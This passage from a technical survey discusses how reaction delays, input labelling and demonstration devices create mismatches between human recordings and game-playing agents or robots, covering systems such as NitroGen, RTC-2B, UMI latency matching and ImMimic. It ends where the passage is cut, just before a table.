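A fixed delay matches a person's average reaction time but not its variation. People react faster to sounds than to images, and Firoiu and colleagues note that *Melee* professionals therefore sometimes listen for cues. People also take longer to make complicated decisions, as the *Frostbite* player did. An agent with a 15-frame delay reacts equally late to everything, so it is slower than a person in some situations and faster in others.

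People partly make up for their slow reactions by anticipating. Forward prediction imitates some of this by predicting where the agent's own character will be. But a good player also learns an opponent's habits during a match and acts before the opponent does. A clone can learn what players usually do next, because the replays contain many successful guesses. Adapting to a particular opponent requires remembering more of the match. MIMIC's network receives only the last 256 frames, or 4.3 seconds, so it can't use a habit the opponent showed a minute earlier.

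A delay also doesn't make the agent's inputs less precise. Suppose a technique requires pressing a button on one exact frame, and a person who aims for that frame is equally likely to press it one frame early, on time or one frame late. The person succeeds a third of the time, while an agent that can predict the right frame succeeds every time, because a constant delay shifts all its presses by the same amount. A clone that samples its actions from the predicted probabilities may reproduce some of the human errors, but reinforcement learning would soon remove them. Varying the delay at random and adding small errors to the stick positions could make the contest more even. Training under these conditions would favor techniques that still work when the timing is slightly off, which people also prefer.

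## General game-playing models: whether the game waits for the agent

AlphaStar and the *Melee* agents could act faster than people, so their developers slowed them down. Many agents from 2025 and 2026 are slower than people because they are large networks, and some also write out their reasoning before choosing an action. These networks are often trained on human play from many games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response in one set of game tests.

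A slow model creates a mismatch when it acts, even if the recordings, images and controls match the agent's perfectly. The game moves on by a quarter of a second before a person responds, but may move on by several seconds before the model does. Developers can either pause the game until the model answers (synchronous play) or keep it running (real-time play), in which case the agent needs some way to cope with its delay.

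### NitroGen: reading inputs off the screen

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent by behavioural cloning on 40,000 hours of online video from more than 1,000 games. VPT inferred players' inputs from their effects in the game, but *NitroGen* used videos that display the inputs. Some players run software that draws a controller in a corner of the picture and highlights each button they press. The practice began mainly among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible.

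The team turned these videos into training data in five steps:

1. Collect videos with a controller overlay. They found 71,000 hours from 818 creators.
2. Compare 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of controllers, and crop the area that matches best.
3. Run a network on pairs of consecutive frames to identify the pressed buttons and the positions of the two sticks.
4. Keep only the stretches in which the player is pressing or moving something at least half the time. This left 55% of the data.
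5. Mask the overlay, so that the policy can't learn to read the correct action off the screen.

Early VPT clones stood still because they were trained on all the footage and predicted "do nothing" too often. The filter in step 4 addresses this problem, but it also removes long waits that were the right choice, such as standing still until an enemy attacks.

To train the network in step 3, the team drew controllers in random states onto game footage, which gave them 8 million frames with known inputs. They tested the network on recordings of six games for which they had logged the real inputs. It identified buttons with 96% accuracy and explained 84% of the variance in stick position.

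Magne and colleagues note that the overlay software introduces small delays. If the overlay shows a press late, the label falls on a later frame than it should, which adds to the player's reaction delay. A single action offset could correct the average lag, but not the probable variation in lag between creators' computers.

### One controller for every game

NitroGen uses the same action space in every game, with 16 binary buttons and four numbers for the positions of the two sticks. A network can therefore apply what it learns in one game to others, and the agent can send any input that the players sent.

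But the same input can have different effects for different players, because they choose their own stick sensitivity and button layout. If half the players of a game jump with one button and half with another, their recordings show the same jump with two different labels. A clone then learns to press each button half the time, although only one works in the agent's copy of the game.

The policy receives a single 256×256-pixel image and predicts an action chunk, a sequence of 16 future actions. The team found that predicting chunks made play more consistent than predicting one action at a time. Adding earlier images didn't help, which they attribute to the kind of game they used, where the current image usually provides enough context. It wouldn't in *Breakout*, where one image doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

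### Freezing the game's clock

Magne and colleagues tested NitroGen on 30 tasks in ten commercial games. These games have no command to make them wait for an agent, so they wrote software that intercepts the system clock. The software stops the clock while the network computes, which also pauses a game that uses the clock for its physics. When the actions are ready, the software lets the game advance frame by frame. They leave real-time play to future work, so their success rates describe an agent with no computing delay.

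Pausing a game many times a second could disturb its physics, and the game would then respond differently to the agent's actions than to the players'. To check this, the team recorded people playing several games for five minutes each, in sections that should have no randomness. They then replayed the inputs from the same starting position, once without pauses and once with frequent pauses of random length.

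In games with continuous inputs, such as stick positions, the replay visibly diverged from the original after about one minute. In games with only discrete inputs, this took about three minutes. The times were the same with and without pauses, so Magne and colleagues conclude that small errors build up in any replay and that pausing does not cause them.

This is good evidence that pausing has no large or immediate effect on the physics, but weaker evidence that the paused and unpaused games are identical, since the drift that happens anyway could mask a small effect. The team also avoided random enemy behaviour, which matters a great deal in the 11 combat tasks.

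The test doesn't show how NitroGen would play in real time. The test replayed human inputs on schedule, but an agent's inputs would arrive late in a running game.

The drift also limits how researchers can store recordings of these games. The Atari Grand Challenge saved only the players' inputs and recreated the frames later, which worked because its emulator was deterministic. In a modern game that drifts after a minute, the recreated frames would soon stop matching the inputs, so the video has to be saved during play. Drift is less of a problem for an agent than for a replay, because the agent chooses each action from the current screen.

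### How much pausing changes the scores

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 170 tasks in 34 browser games, also pauses the game while the model computes, so that scores measure the quality of decisions instead of the speed of responses. In a running game, a character can fall off a platform during a two-second wait. A second version, GameWorld-RT, keeps the game running.

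*AutoPILOT* (2026) describes AFK-Bench, a benchmark that runs the same game under both a paused and a real-time clock to measure how much delay harms an agent's play. Under the paused clock, the game and any macro the agent has started stop during each model call. Under the real-time clock, the game keeps running during the call. The benchmark also separates games in which an idle player loses health or a life from those in which an idle player only loses time, because the same delay does much more harm in the first kind.

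The best-known figures come from tests of Gamer, a model from the games company miHoYo and researchers at the National University of Singapore and Tsinghua University, as Sada (2026), in *miHoYo develops AI model that can play complex games*, reports. Its first training stage, called continued pre-training, took an existing model and trained it on about 2,400 hours of gameplay from public collections and from miHoYo's own *Honkai: Star Rail*. Luo and colleagues give the average scores on four public benchmarks, with the game running, and the loss compared with a paused game. Adding the two gives the paused score:

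| | Game pauses | Game keeps running | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 17.6 | 34.5 |
| Gamer, 8 billion parameters, first stage only | 33.9 | 29.5 | 4.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol clearly outperforms the smaller model, which was trained on human play, but only when the game waits for the agent. When it doesn't, GPT-5.6 Sol loses two-thirds of its score and the smaller model loses about an eighth, which leaves GPT-5.6 Sol clearly behind. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general-purpose model, so the two differ in size and speed as well as training. Speed alone could explain the result, so it doesn't show that training on human play protects a model from delay.

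A newer OpenAI model shows the same reversal. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) compares GPT-6.1 Sol with a fast decision model called Jev on ten tasks in each of six types of game. With the game paused, GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six types. With the game running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. The models received the state of the game as text, so difficulty reading the screen can't explain the drop. The test isn't perfectly controlled, because the models' input included clock information that changed with the pace of the game.

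Pausing the game removes a small model's main advantage, which is speed. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes Open-P2P, a family of models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on recorded play from many games and small enough to control 3D games in real time on a consumer graphics card. On five paused games from *OmniGameArena* (2026), Open-P2P averaged 0.037 out of 1, according to *From Game Generation to Game Playing*. NitroGen averaged 0.064. The largest version of GameScaling reached 0.361. GameScaling is a family of models from miHoYo researchers and university partners (TechNode, *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games*, 2026).

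These low scores show that many other mismatches remain even when the game waits for the agent. The games were new to the agents and came with written instructions, which NitroGen cannot follow.

Whether pausing the game is acceptable depends on how the agent is used. *miHoYo、ゲームを遊ぶAIの研究成果を公開* (松本, 2026) reports that miHoYo's researchers envision using Gamer for automated game testing. A studio can pause its own game during a test, but an agent that plays with or against people has to keep up with them.

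### A teacher that plans for the moment its action lands

One remedy changes the demonstrations. For *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, a coding agent wrote both the training games and scripted teachers to play them. To allow for delay, a teacher does the following at each decision:

1. Read the exact state of the game.
2. List the key presses and mouse movements that it has already sent but that have not yet taken effect.
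3. Calculate what the state will be once they have.
4. Choose an action for that predicted state.
5. Release any held key early if the pending movement would carry the character too far.

The software then saves the action together with the current image. The *Melee* agents predicted the future state in a similar way, but had to learn the prediction with a network.

For example, in the generated game Laser Maintenance Bridge, the character walks at 7 units a second towards a gap in a bridge. If the teacher presses "jump" at the edge and the jump starts 50 milliseconds later, the character has walked 0.35 units past the edge and falls. A teacher that knows the delay presses the key 0.35 units before the edge. It estimates the delay during play from how far the character has moved since it pressed the forward key.

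In tests with a simplified copy of the game, the teacher succeeded in all 120 attempts at normal timing and in 119 of 120 with three frames of added delay and varying time between decisions.

Script2Play, the student trained on these demonstrations, receives only the written instruction and the current image. The teacher's choice also depends on pending inputs, which the student does not receive. The right action for the same image can therefore differ depending on whether a key press is still pending, and the student will learn an average of the two actions. The correction also matches the teacher's delay, which may differ from the student's.

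A Minecraft experiment compared scripted and human demonstrations, using about 8.7 hours of each and the same starting model. The human clips came from the VPT contractors. After five passes through the data, the model trained on scripted demonstrations completed 53.3% of tasks absent from its training data, while the model trained on human demonstrations completed 35.1%. Increasing the human play to 40.4 hours raised that rate to only 40.6%.

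Timing may explain part of this gap, but the datasets also differed in many other ways. The scripted data contained only successful attempts at one clearly stated task, while the contractors had been playing freely or pursuing goals of their own. A direct test would be to pair each action in the scripted demonstrations with the image from 250 milliseconds later and train a second student on the result.

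### Training with a delay and a visible queue

A developer can also include the delay in the agent's training and add the pending actions to its input. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, did both with RTC-2B, a model of two billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before each group of actions. Time advances in ticks of 200 milliseconds, and the agent works like this:

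1. The software sends the model recent images and the list of actions still in the queue.
2. While the model reasons, the game keeps running and carries out one queued action per tick.
3. The model's reply is a new chunk of actions, which the software adds to the end of the queue.
4. The model receives the latest images and the updated queue, and starts again.

The model can't change or remove actions already in the queue, so it has to plan for the situation they will lead to.

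Let L be the time the model takes to reply, P the playing time of the actions still queued when it starts its reply, and C the playing time of the new chunk. The queue lasts until the reply arrives only if P ≥ L. The new chunk must then last until the next reply arrives, so C ≥ L as well. The model must therefore plan P + C ahead, which is at least 2L.

Suppose all three values are 3 seconds. If an obstacle appears just before the model receives its images, the agent first responds to it 3 seconds later, when the queue has run out. If the obstacle appears just afterwards, the model has to finish its current reply first, and the response comes after about 6 seconds. The queue keeps the agent moving, but the agent still takes 12 to 24 times as long to react as a person who needs 250 milliseconds.

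Qiu and colleagues first trained RTC-2B to imitate Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that played through the same queue. This avoided a mismatch in controls between demonstrator and learner. They then trained RTC-2B with reinforcement learning on 395 browser games. Imitation raised average progress on 31 GameWorld tasks from 5.1% to 17.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 21.8%.

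During reinforcement learning, the game paused while the model wrote its reply, then played exactly 3 seconds of queued actions before adding the new chunk, so the simulated delay was always the same. During testing, the game kept running while the model wrote. The software held back any reply that came in under 3 seconds, so replies could be later than in training but never earlier.

Half the replies were available after about 3 seconds, but one in twenty took more than 5.29 seconds. With 3 seconds of actions in the queue, such a reply leaves the agent without any input for at least 2.3 seconds, or about 11 ticks. Invalid replies also leave gaps, because they add nothing to the queue. The table shows how often the queue was empty:

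| | Actions requested per reply | Median time to reply | Ticks with an empty queue | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 seconds | 3.91 s | 53% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 seconds | 4.28 s | 43% | 26.5% |
| RTC-2B | 3 seconds | 2.57 s | 25% | 21.8% |

Longer chunks improved the larger model's average, even though they made it react later. The gains came in platform games and puzzles. In arcade games its progress fell slightly, from 13.3% to 12.1%.

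The results don't show how much the difference between the two clocks lowered RTC-2B's performance. Measuring that would require testing it on the same tasks with a fixed 3-second delay. Scores in *Stack*, a game in which the player drops moving blocks onto a tower, hint at the effect. After further training on *Stack* by imitation, the agent averaged 3.5 layers in a simulator with the fixed delay and 2.25 in the original running game. Reinforcement learning raised these averages to 4.0 and 3.25. But the simulator was a copy built by another AI model, so its physics and graphics may also have differed from the original's, and each average comes from only four or eight games.

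### A slow planner with a fast controller

The third remedy divides the work between two models. A slow planner looks at the game and chooses a goal, such as chopping down a particular tree. A small, fast controller then chooses the key presses to achieve it. While the controller acts, the planner works on the next goal. This helps because goals stay valid for longer than key presses. A jump three seconds late is useless, but chopping the tree is probably still a good idea after the same delay.

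Luo and colleagues describe several systems of this kind. TaskFrame combines a nine-billion-parameter planner with a controller that acts at every step of Minecraft. It killed its target in 51% of combat tasks, compared with 31% for JARVIS-VLA, while both scored close to the maximum on mining. Fast control could explain this pattern, because enemies move and ore doesn't, but the two systems also differ in other ways. In *PUBG*, a commercial shooter, a language model makes high-level choices for an AI teammate, and a faster layer handles movement and combat.

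The planner and controller also have to exchange information. *The Latent Bridge* describes a reasoning model that takes about 1.5 seconds per response and a reactive model that acts in milliseconds. At 15 decisions a second, the reactive model makes about 22 decisions for each response from the reasoning model. The researchers trained only the connection between the two models.

Errors also compound across subtasks. If a controller completes 95% of its subtasks, it completes ten in a row only 60% of the time. Tang and colleagues say this is why they trained HiSTEVE's controller with reinforcement learning after imitation. HiSTEVE also has a separate detector that flags when a subtask may be finished, so that the planner doesn't move on too early.

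Human recordings suit the controller better than the planner, because they contain key presses but not the player's intentions. Lu and colleagues recorded about 2,000 hours of free play and 2,000 hours of assigned tasks in *Grand Theft Auto V*, and used all of it to teach their agent to act. They added written instructions, reasoning and progress notes to about 1,200 hours of the assigned tasks, each at the moment it became relevant, so that the agent could also learn when to revise its plan.

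One model can also both reason and act, at different speeds. *Lumine* describes an agent that receives five images a second and sends 30 actions a second, or six per image. The agent writes out its reasoning only when the situation calls for it. It finished the five-hour opening story of *Genshin Impact* about as efficiently as a person. A successor, Lumine 2, came out on 2 December 2026. Kaneko (2026) reports in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる* that it can finish *Cyberpunk 2077* in under 24 hours, though its ability varies a lot between games.

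Qiu and colleagues took the division further by moving all the slow thinking to the time between attempts. Qwen3.8-27B wrote a program to play each game, studied recordings of the program's attempts, and revised it up to seven times. Only the program acted during play, typically taking 5.5 milliseconds per move in the puzzle game *2048*. The programs averaged 47.8% progress across all 170 GameWorld tasks, compared with 30.9% for RTC-2B. This comparison favours the programs somewhat, since each run counted the best of up to eight attempts. On the 31-task subset, the programs also scored higher than the same 27-billion-parameter model playing directly, with 32.3% compared with 26.5%.

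### Matching inputs to frames in desktop recordings

None of these methods corrects errors in human recordings. Researchers who log a player's keyboard and mouse still have to decide which inputs belong to which image. Lu and colleagues timestamped every controller input so they could later shift the inputs relative to the video. D2E, which varied how far its labelling model could look ahead, groups inputs into 50-millisecond intervals when scoring that model.

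Lumine and Script2Play use a text format that covers 200 milliseconds at a time. In Script2Play's version, each line contains one total mouse movement and four groups of keys, one for every 50 milliseconds. The agent spreads the mouse movement over the 200 milliseconds.

This is precise enough for most key presses, but it can lose quick mouse movements. If a player flicks the mouse 60 units to the right and 60 back within one interval, the movements sum to zero and disappear from the data. Script2Play's teachers don't have this problem because they act in the same format as the student. Anyone who converts human recordings to this format should check how often the mouse changes direction within an interval.

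### Recovering key presses from video

Most gameplay videos have neither an input log nor an input overlay. Pillai and colleagues studied how well a network can tell from the video alone which of five keys a player is holding, using small amounts of data from the racing game *Trackmania* and from *Cyberpunk 2077*. Their inverse dynamics model receives five frames, covering a quarter of a second, and predicts the keys held during the middle one.

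They argue that average accuracy is misleading here. In *Trackmania*, players press "forward" about four times as often as "left" or "right", so a model that always answers "forward" looks better than it is. They therefore report a separate F1 score for each key. This score combines the share of predicted presses that were real with the share of real presses that the model found, and 1 is perfect:

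| Key | *Trackmania* | *Cyberpunk 2077* |
|---|---|---|
| W (forward) | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| A (left) | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| S (brake or backward) | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| D (right) | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Space | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The network's design made the largest difference. A simple network averaged 0.37 across the five *Trackmania* keys, and the best design without extra inputs averaged 0.75. Adding an estimate of how each part of the picture was moving as an input raised the average to 0.79.

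Many of the remaining errors come from images that are consistent with more than one input. A car keeps moving after the driver releases the accelerator key, so a moving car doesn't mean the key is still down. When a car is stuck against a barrier, the camera can swing in a way that makes reversing to the right look like driving forward to the left. When a driver steers into a wall, the only visible change may be the angle of the wheels. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, the model sometimes mistook walking backward for walking forward.

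When the picture is ambiguous, the model can simply predict what players usually do. Pillai and colleagues found that their best model was only slightly better than a *Trackmania*-playing policy that predicts the next key presses without looking ahead. The policy scored about 0.9 for "forward" and 0.8 for each direction. The researchers suspect that their model partly learned the players' average habits. Labels produced this way would be least reliable when a player does something unusual, such as recovering from a mistake, and those moments are the most important for training a clone.

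More data helps but doesn't remove the problem. D2E's labelling model was trained on 259 hours of human recordings and about 1,000 hours of automatically labelled play. Pillai and colleagues report that it identified 63% of keyboard inputs in *Battlefield 6* and 28% in *Ogu and the Secret Forest*, neither of which was in its training data.

Recording lag is also hard to distinguish from a delay in the game itself. Pillai and colleagues suggest correcting the lag with inferred keys, and one could do this by shifting the input log until it best matches those keys. But if a car starts to turn 100 milliseconds after the key press, the recording looks the same as one in which the car turns at once and the video runs 100 milliseconds late. A labelling model trained on recordings with that lag would learn it as part of the game. To separate the two, one would need to measure the lag using a key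 with an immediate effect, such as one that opens a menu.

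## Robots: demonstrations given through teleoperation and handheld devices

A game receives button presses in the same form from a person and an agent, but robots have no such common input. People demonstrate robot tasks with a device that turns hand movements into machine movements, and the device affects how fast they work, how much they can feel and what they attempt. The trained robot then acts through cameras, motors and a computer, which each add a delay.

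### How the device shapes the demonstration

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The operator may push and twist a SpaceMouse (a knob that senses movement in every direction), hold a virtual-reality controller, or move a hand in front of a camera. In leader–follower teleoperation, the operator moves a small copy of the robot arm, and the robot matches its joint angles. In kinesthetic teaching, the person guides the robot through the task by hand. Some teams collect demonstrations without a robot by recording a bare hand or a handheld gripper.

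Teleoperation is a slow way to record demonstrations. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Manipulation Interface*, counted how many demonstrations the same operator could record in 15 minutes with a bare hand, a handheld gripper, and teleoperation through a SpaceMouse. On a task that involved placing an espresso cup on a saucer, the gripper was more than three times as fast as the SpaceMouse, but only 48% as fast as the bare hand. The SpaceMouse was slower partly because objects have to be reset between attempts, which is quicker for someone standing next to them. When the task was to toss objects into bins, the gripper reached 64% of the bare hand's rate, and the operator made no successful tosses with the SpaceMouse.

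*Contact Imitation Interface* (2026) reports a similar 15-minute test on tasks that depend on touch. The new interface yielded 2.3 times as many demonstrations of installing a light bulb as teleoperation with hand and wrist tracking. Teleoperation produced no successful demonstrations of picking up a coin. Each test used one operator and came from the team that had built the faster device, so the ratios may overstate that device's advantage. The failures at tossing and coin picking are more important, because if a device can't do a task at all, more recording time won't produce demonstrations of it.

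The operator of a remote robot often feels nothing when the robot touches something. GELLO, a 3D-printed leader arm that costs less than $300, originally gave no force feedback. *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025) added it, but the paper's user study found no significant difference in usability across all participants. *LocoPilot* (2026) also describes a leader arm that lets the operator feel contact. Its software estimates the external forces on the follower robot from its motor currents, then applies matching torques to the leader's joints.

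*How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) compares kinesthetic teaching with teleoperation through a virtual-reality controller and a SpaceMouse. Kinesthetic teaching led to the best policies, and people found it the easiest way to control the robot. They did not want to use it for large datasets, though, because it is tiring and the robot has to replay each motion afterwards, which takes extra time. Its recordings had more consistent actions, while teleoperation covered a wider range of situations. Consistency and coverage were both associated with better data, so the paper recommends adding a little kinesthetic teaching to a larger set of virtual-reality recordings.

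Tests with experienced operators may also understate how hard a device is to use. For *Hand2Robot* (2026), three adults aged 28 to 85 who had never used teleoperation devices each recorded 20 demonstrations of a cube task with a SpaceMouse, then 20 with a Meta Quest 3 headset, then 20 with their bare hands. The researchers trained a policy on each of the nine datasets and tested it 30 times on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The quality of the data depended heavily on the person with the first two interfaces, but not with bare hands. However, everyone used the interfaces in the same order, so they had practised the task most by the time they used their hands. The bare-hand system also converts the hand's motion and redraws the images, so the test compares whole recording systems, not just devices.

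A bare hand can also make movements that the robot can't. *DexUMI* addresses this action mismatch with a wearable exoskeleton that restricts the person's hand to motions the robot hand can make. The wearer still touches the objects directly. Software replaces the human hand in the video with an image of the robot's. Policies trained this way succeeded 86% of the time on average across two robot hands.

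### Human and machine-generated demonstrations

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied how human recordings differ from a program's. Their benchmark, robomimic, has three kinds of data. For each task, one skilled operator recorded 200 demonstrations, and six operators of varying skill recorded 50 each. For the two easiest tasks, the team also recorded a reinforcement learning agent's attempts at regular stages of its training, so the agent's data mixes good and bad play.

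They compared behavioural cloning with and without a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. They also tested offline reinforcement learning, which learns action values from fixed recordings and a reward for finishing the task, without any practice. Two common algorithms of this type were BCQ and CQL. The table shows success rates in simulation, with the exact positions of objects as input:

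| Task | Demonstrator | Clone | Clone with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | program | 65% | 71% | 91% | 64% |
| Move a can | program | 65% | 69% | 75% | 1% |
| Move a can | one skilled person | 95% | 100% | 89% | 38% |
| Move a can | six people | 86% | 100% | 63% | 22% |
| Put a nut on a rod | one skilled person | 79% | 84% | 50% | 5% |
| Put a nut on a rod | six people | 53% | 78% | 14% | 1% |
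| Pass a hammer between two arms | one skilled person | 17% | 71% | 7% | 0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | six people | 11% | 65% | 3% | 0% |

BCQ outperformed both behavioral cloning methods on the program-generated data but did worse than both on every human dataset in the table. CQL failed on the can task even with program-generated data, so human demonstrators alone can't explain its poor results.

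A diagnostic test casts doubt on one possible explanation, that offline reinforcement learning needs failures to learn from and the program's data contained more of them. From each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded one successful attempt and one in which the can landed outside the bin. The reward should have made the difference obvious, yet BCQ succeeded only 45% of the time, compared with 64% for plain cloning and 70% for cloning with memory.

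Memory helps with human data because a person's next action may depend on a plan, an earlier event or the handling of the device. On the can task, memory eliminated the clone's failures when it was trained on human data, but only reduced them from 35% to 31% when it was trained on the program's data. The largest gain came on the hammer task, but some of that gain may be due to the task's length, which is among the longest, rather than the kind of demonstrator. On the hardest task, assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it, memory raised success from 20% to 67% with camera images but lowered it from 29% to 19% with exact object positions.

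Giving the clone more information about the robot could make it perform worse. Adding the speed of the robot's hand, or the positions and speeds of its joints, cut success by 49% to 88% in relative terms when the clone also received exact object positions. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect overfitting. The clone can also infer from the robot's speed what the operator was just doing, so it may learn to continue the last movement, just as a cloned driving policy can learn to stay stopped.

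The team used the six operators to compare levels of skill. On the nut task, a clone with memory succeeded 66% of the time with 100 demonstrations from the two best operators and 39% with 100 from the two worst. Adding the worst operators' data to the best operators' raised its success rate to 73% but lowered plain cloning's from 59% to 47%, so whether weak demonstrations are worth keeping depends on the policy. All the operators used the same teleoperation platform, so the study can't show how much the device contributed to their slow or clumsy movements.

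On a real robot arm, a behavior-cloned policy with memory, trained on 200 demonstrations per task, lifted the cube in 97% of attempts and moved the can in 73%, but completed the wrench task in only 3%.

### Commanded and achieved positions

Leader–follower arms record both the position where the operator put the leader and the position the follower reached at each moment. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced ALOHA, a system with two leader arms and two followers. Its recordings use the leader's position as the action because the difference between the two positions determines how hard the robot pushes.

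The follower's controller works roughly like a spring that pulls it towards the leader:

force = stiffness × (leader position − follower position)

Suppose an operator uses the robot to wipe a table. The operator moves the leader 2 centimetres below the table top, but the follower stops at the surface. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the robot presses down with 500 × 0.02 = 10 newtons. If the recording used the follower's position as the action, the command would be the height of the table top, and a robot that carried it out would touch the table without pressing on it.

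The leader's and follower's positions also differ while the arm moves freely, because the follower lags behind the leader. If the follower is 100 milliseconds behind while moving at 20 centimetres a second, the gap is 2 centimetres. A robot that receives the follower's recorded path as its commands will lag behind that path too.

In *Beyond Implicit Force*, Wong, Liu and Dayoub (2026) tested how much it matters whether a policy predicts the leader's future positions or the follower's, using a real ALOHA system with one pair of arms. They trained a version of ACT for each target. ACT, the policy designed for ALOHA, predicts an action chunk from camera images and the follower's joint positions. They also trained both versions with an extra input, an estimate of each joint's torque from its motor current.

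The four tasks were following a surface, inserting an object, distinguishing hard from soft objects that looked the same, and stopping at a certain force. Predicting the follower's positions caused severe failures where the tasks depended on force. Adding torque as an input restored good performance and also improved the version that predicted the leader's positions, which had struggled to distinguish stiffness and control force precisely.

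The recovery is a little surprising if force comes only from the position gap, because the torque-aware version still learned to command positions the follower had reached. This suggests that part of the problem was missing information. An arm barely touching a surface can look the same in images and joint angles as one pressing hard, but the torque reading distinguishes them.

Kinesthetic teaching has no leader arm, so its recordings contain no such gap. A very accurate controller also shrinks the gap, so better tracking can remove information that the policy was using without the designers' knowledge. Where the robot has force sensors, researchers can restore the missing push by measuring the contact force during the demonstration and shifting each recorded position in the direction of that force.

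### The Universal Manipulation Interface

Chi and colleagues' handheld gripper, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), records demonstrations without a robot. It has soft 3D-printed fingers and a GoPro camera with a wide-angle lens. The robot carries the same fingers and camera in the same arrangement, so its images look almost identical to those in the demonstrations. Software works out the gripper's path from the video and the camera's motion sensors. It also removes demonstrations that exceed a particular robot's reach or speed.

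The soft fingers preserve some information about force. When a person squeezes an object, the fingers bend and the gripper closes to less than the object's width. The policy copies this gripper width, and the robot's identical fingers bend in the same way.

A correctly recorded path can still fail on the robot if it is described in the wrong coordinates. Chi and colleagues trained policies for the cup task on the same movements described in three ways. The policy succeeded in all 20 attempts when positions were relative to the gripper's current position, in 16 when each step was relative to the one before, and in five when positions were relative to the robot's base. The last result was probably low because the recorded coordinates didn't line up exactly with the robot's.

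#### Measuring and removing the delays

In the recording, the image, the gripper's position and its width all refer to the same moment. On the robot, they arrive at different times, and the arm and gripper respond late to commands. UMI compensates for these delays with latency matching:

1. Measure the camera's delay by filming a code on a computer screen that shows the current time, and comparing that time with the time at which the image arrives. Subtract the screen's own delay.
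2. Measure how old the robot's position readings are when they arrive, using the robot's timestamps or half the time that a message takes to reach the robot and return.
3. Send the gripper a wave of opening and closing commands, and find the time shift that best matches the commands to its measured width. Subtract the delay of the width readings. Do the same for the arm with a teleoperated movement, which is safer than a preset wave.
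4. During play, match every reading to the moment at which the camera took the image.
5. Discard predicted actions whose time has passed, and send the others early enough to take effect at the right moment.

In an example with invented delays, the camera takes 120 milliseconds to deliver an image, and the arm's position readings take 10. The network needs 100 milliseconds to choose actions, the arm takes 100 to carry out a command, and the gripper takes 60.

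An image that arrives at 1,000 milliseconds shows the scene at 880, so the software also estimates the arm's position at 880, by interpolating between the two nearest readings. At 1,100, the network finishes computing a chunk of actions spaced 50 milliseconds apart, starting at 880. An arm command sent at 1,100 would take effect at 1,200, so the software discards the seven arm actions for 880 to 1,180. It sends the next one, for 1,230, at 1,130. The gripper responds faster, so if the robot needs to release an object at 1,230, the software sends that command at 1,170.

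Without latency matching, the policy would receive an image captured at 880 milliseconds together with an arm position measured at 990. The software would send the first action at 1,100, and the arm would carry it out at 1,200, which is 320 milliseconds late. The gripper would respond 40 milliseconds before the arm. If the hand were moving at 1.5 metres a second, the robot would let go 6 centimetres too early.

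Chi and colleagues tested latency matching on the tossing task, with a policy trained on 280 demonstrations. The robot tossed 105 of 120 objects into the correct bin. When the team set all the measured delays to zero and reran the same policy, the robot got 69 into the correct bin. Grasping was barely affected, but the arm moved jerkily, which disrupted the throwing speed, and the gripper released objects at the wrong point.

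The demonstrations, the trained network and the robot all stayed the same, so the drop from 87.5% to 57.5% must come from the timing. This is unusually clear evidence that a recording mismatch hurts performance, though it doesn't measure what perfect timing would achieve. For the other tasks, which didn't require throwing speed, the team ran the robot at half the speed of the demonstrations because it moved more smoothly. They suggested that imperfect delay compensation might explain the difference in smoothness.

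The recording still contains the person's reaction delay, but this may do little harm here. In the example, the first arm action the robot carries out is the one the person would have made 350 milliseconds after the image. As with the *Grand Theft Auto V* agent, that shift is long enough to cover a typical reaction.

### ImMimic and the pace of a human hand

UMI still requires a special gripper. In *ImMimic*, Liu, Shin and colleagues (2025) combined 100 human demonstrations, recorded as ordinary videos of people's hands, with five teleoperated robot demonstrations for each task. They tested the method on two grippers, the Robotiq and the Fin Ray, and two robot hands, the four-fingered Allegro and the five-fingered Ability.

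Demonstrations were much shorter when people used their own hands than when they teleoperated a robot. Picking up and placing a cube took 2.7 seconds on average by hand and between 8.3 and 16.1 seconds by teleoperation, depending on the robot's gripper or hand. Pushing a cube took 1.6 seconds by hand and between 9.2 and 17.0 seconds by teleoperation. Teleoperation also failed more often. When flipping a bagel with a spatula, people succeeded in 98% of attempts with their own hands but in only 28% to 46% through the robot.

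These differences matter because the policy predicts a fixed number of future steps. At 30 steps a second, 32 steps cover 1.07 seconds, which is 40% of the human pick-and-place demonstration but only 13% of the one with the Robotiq gripper. The policy would learn to predict a grasp and most of the lift from the human half of the data, but only a small part of the approach from the robot half.

Liu and colleagues corrected this by resampling the robot data by the ratio of the durations. For the Robotiq gripper, the ratio is 8.33 / 2.66 = 3.13, so 32 human steps correspond to about 100 robot steps. They took 32 evenly spaced steps from those 100. When the policy ran on the robot, they stretched its predictions back to 100 steps, so the robot moved at the pace of teleoperation.

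A single ratio matches only the total duration. An operator may reach for the cube at nearly normal speed and then take much longer to grasp it. To pair individual moments, Liu and colleagues used dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one sequence to match another without changing the order of events. They then mixed each human sample with a matching robot sample:

mixed sample = α × human sample + (1 − α) × robot sample

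They lowered α gradually during training, which moved the human data towards the robot data. The table compares this method with training on the five robot demonstrations alone and with simply adding the human data:

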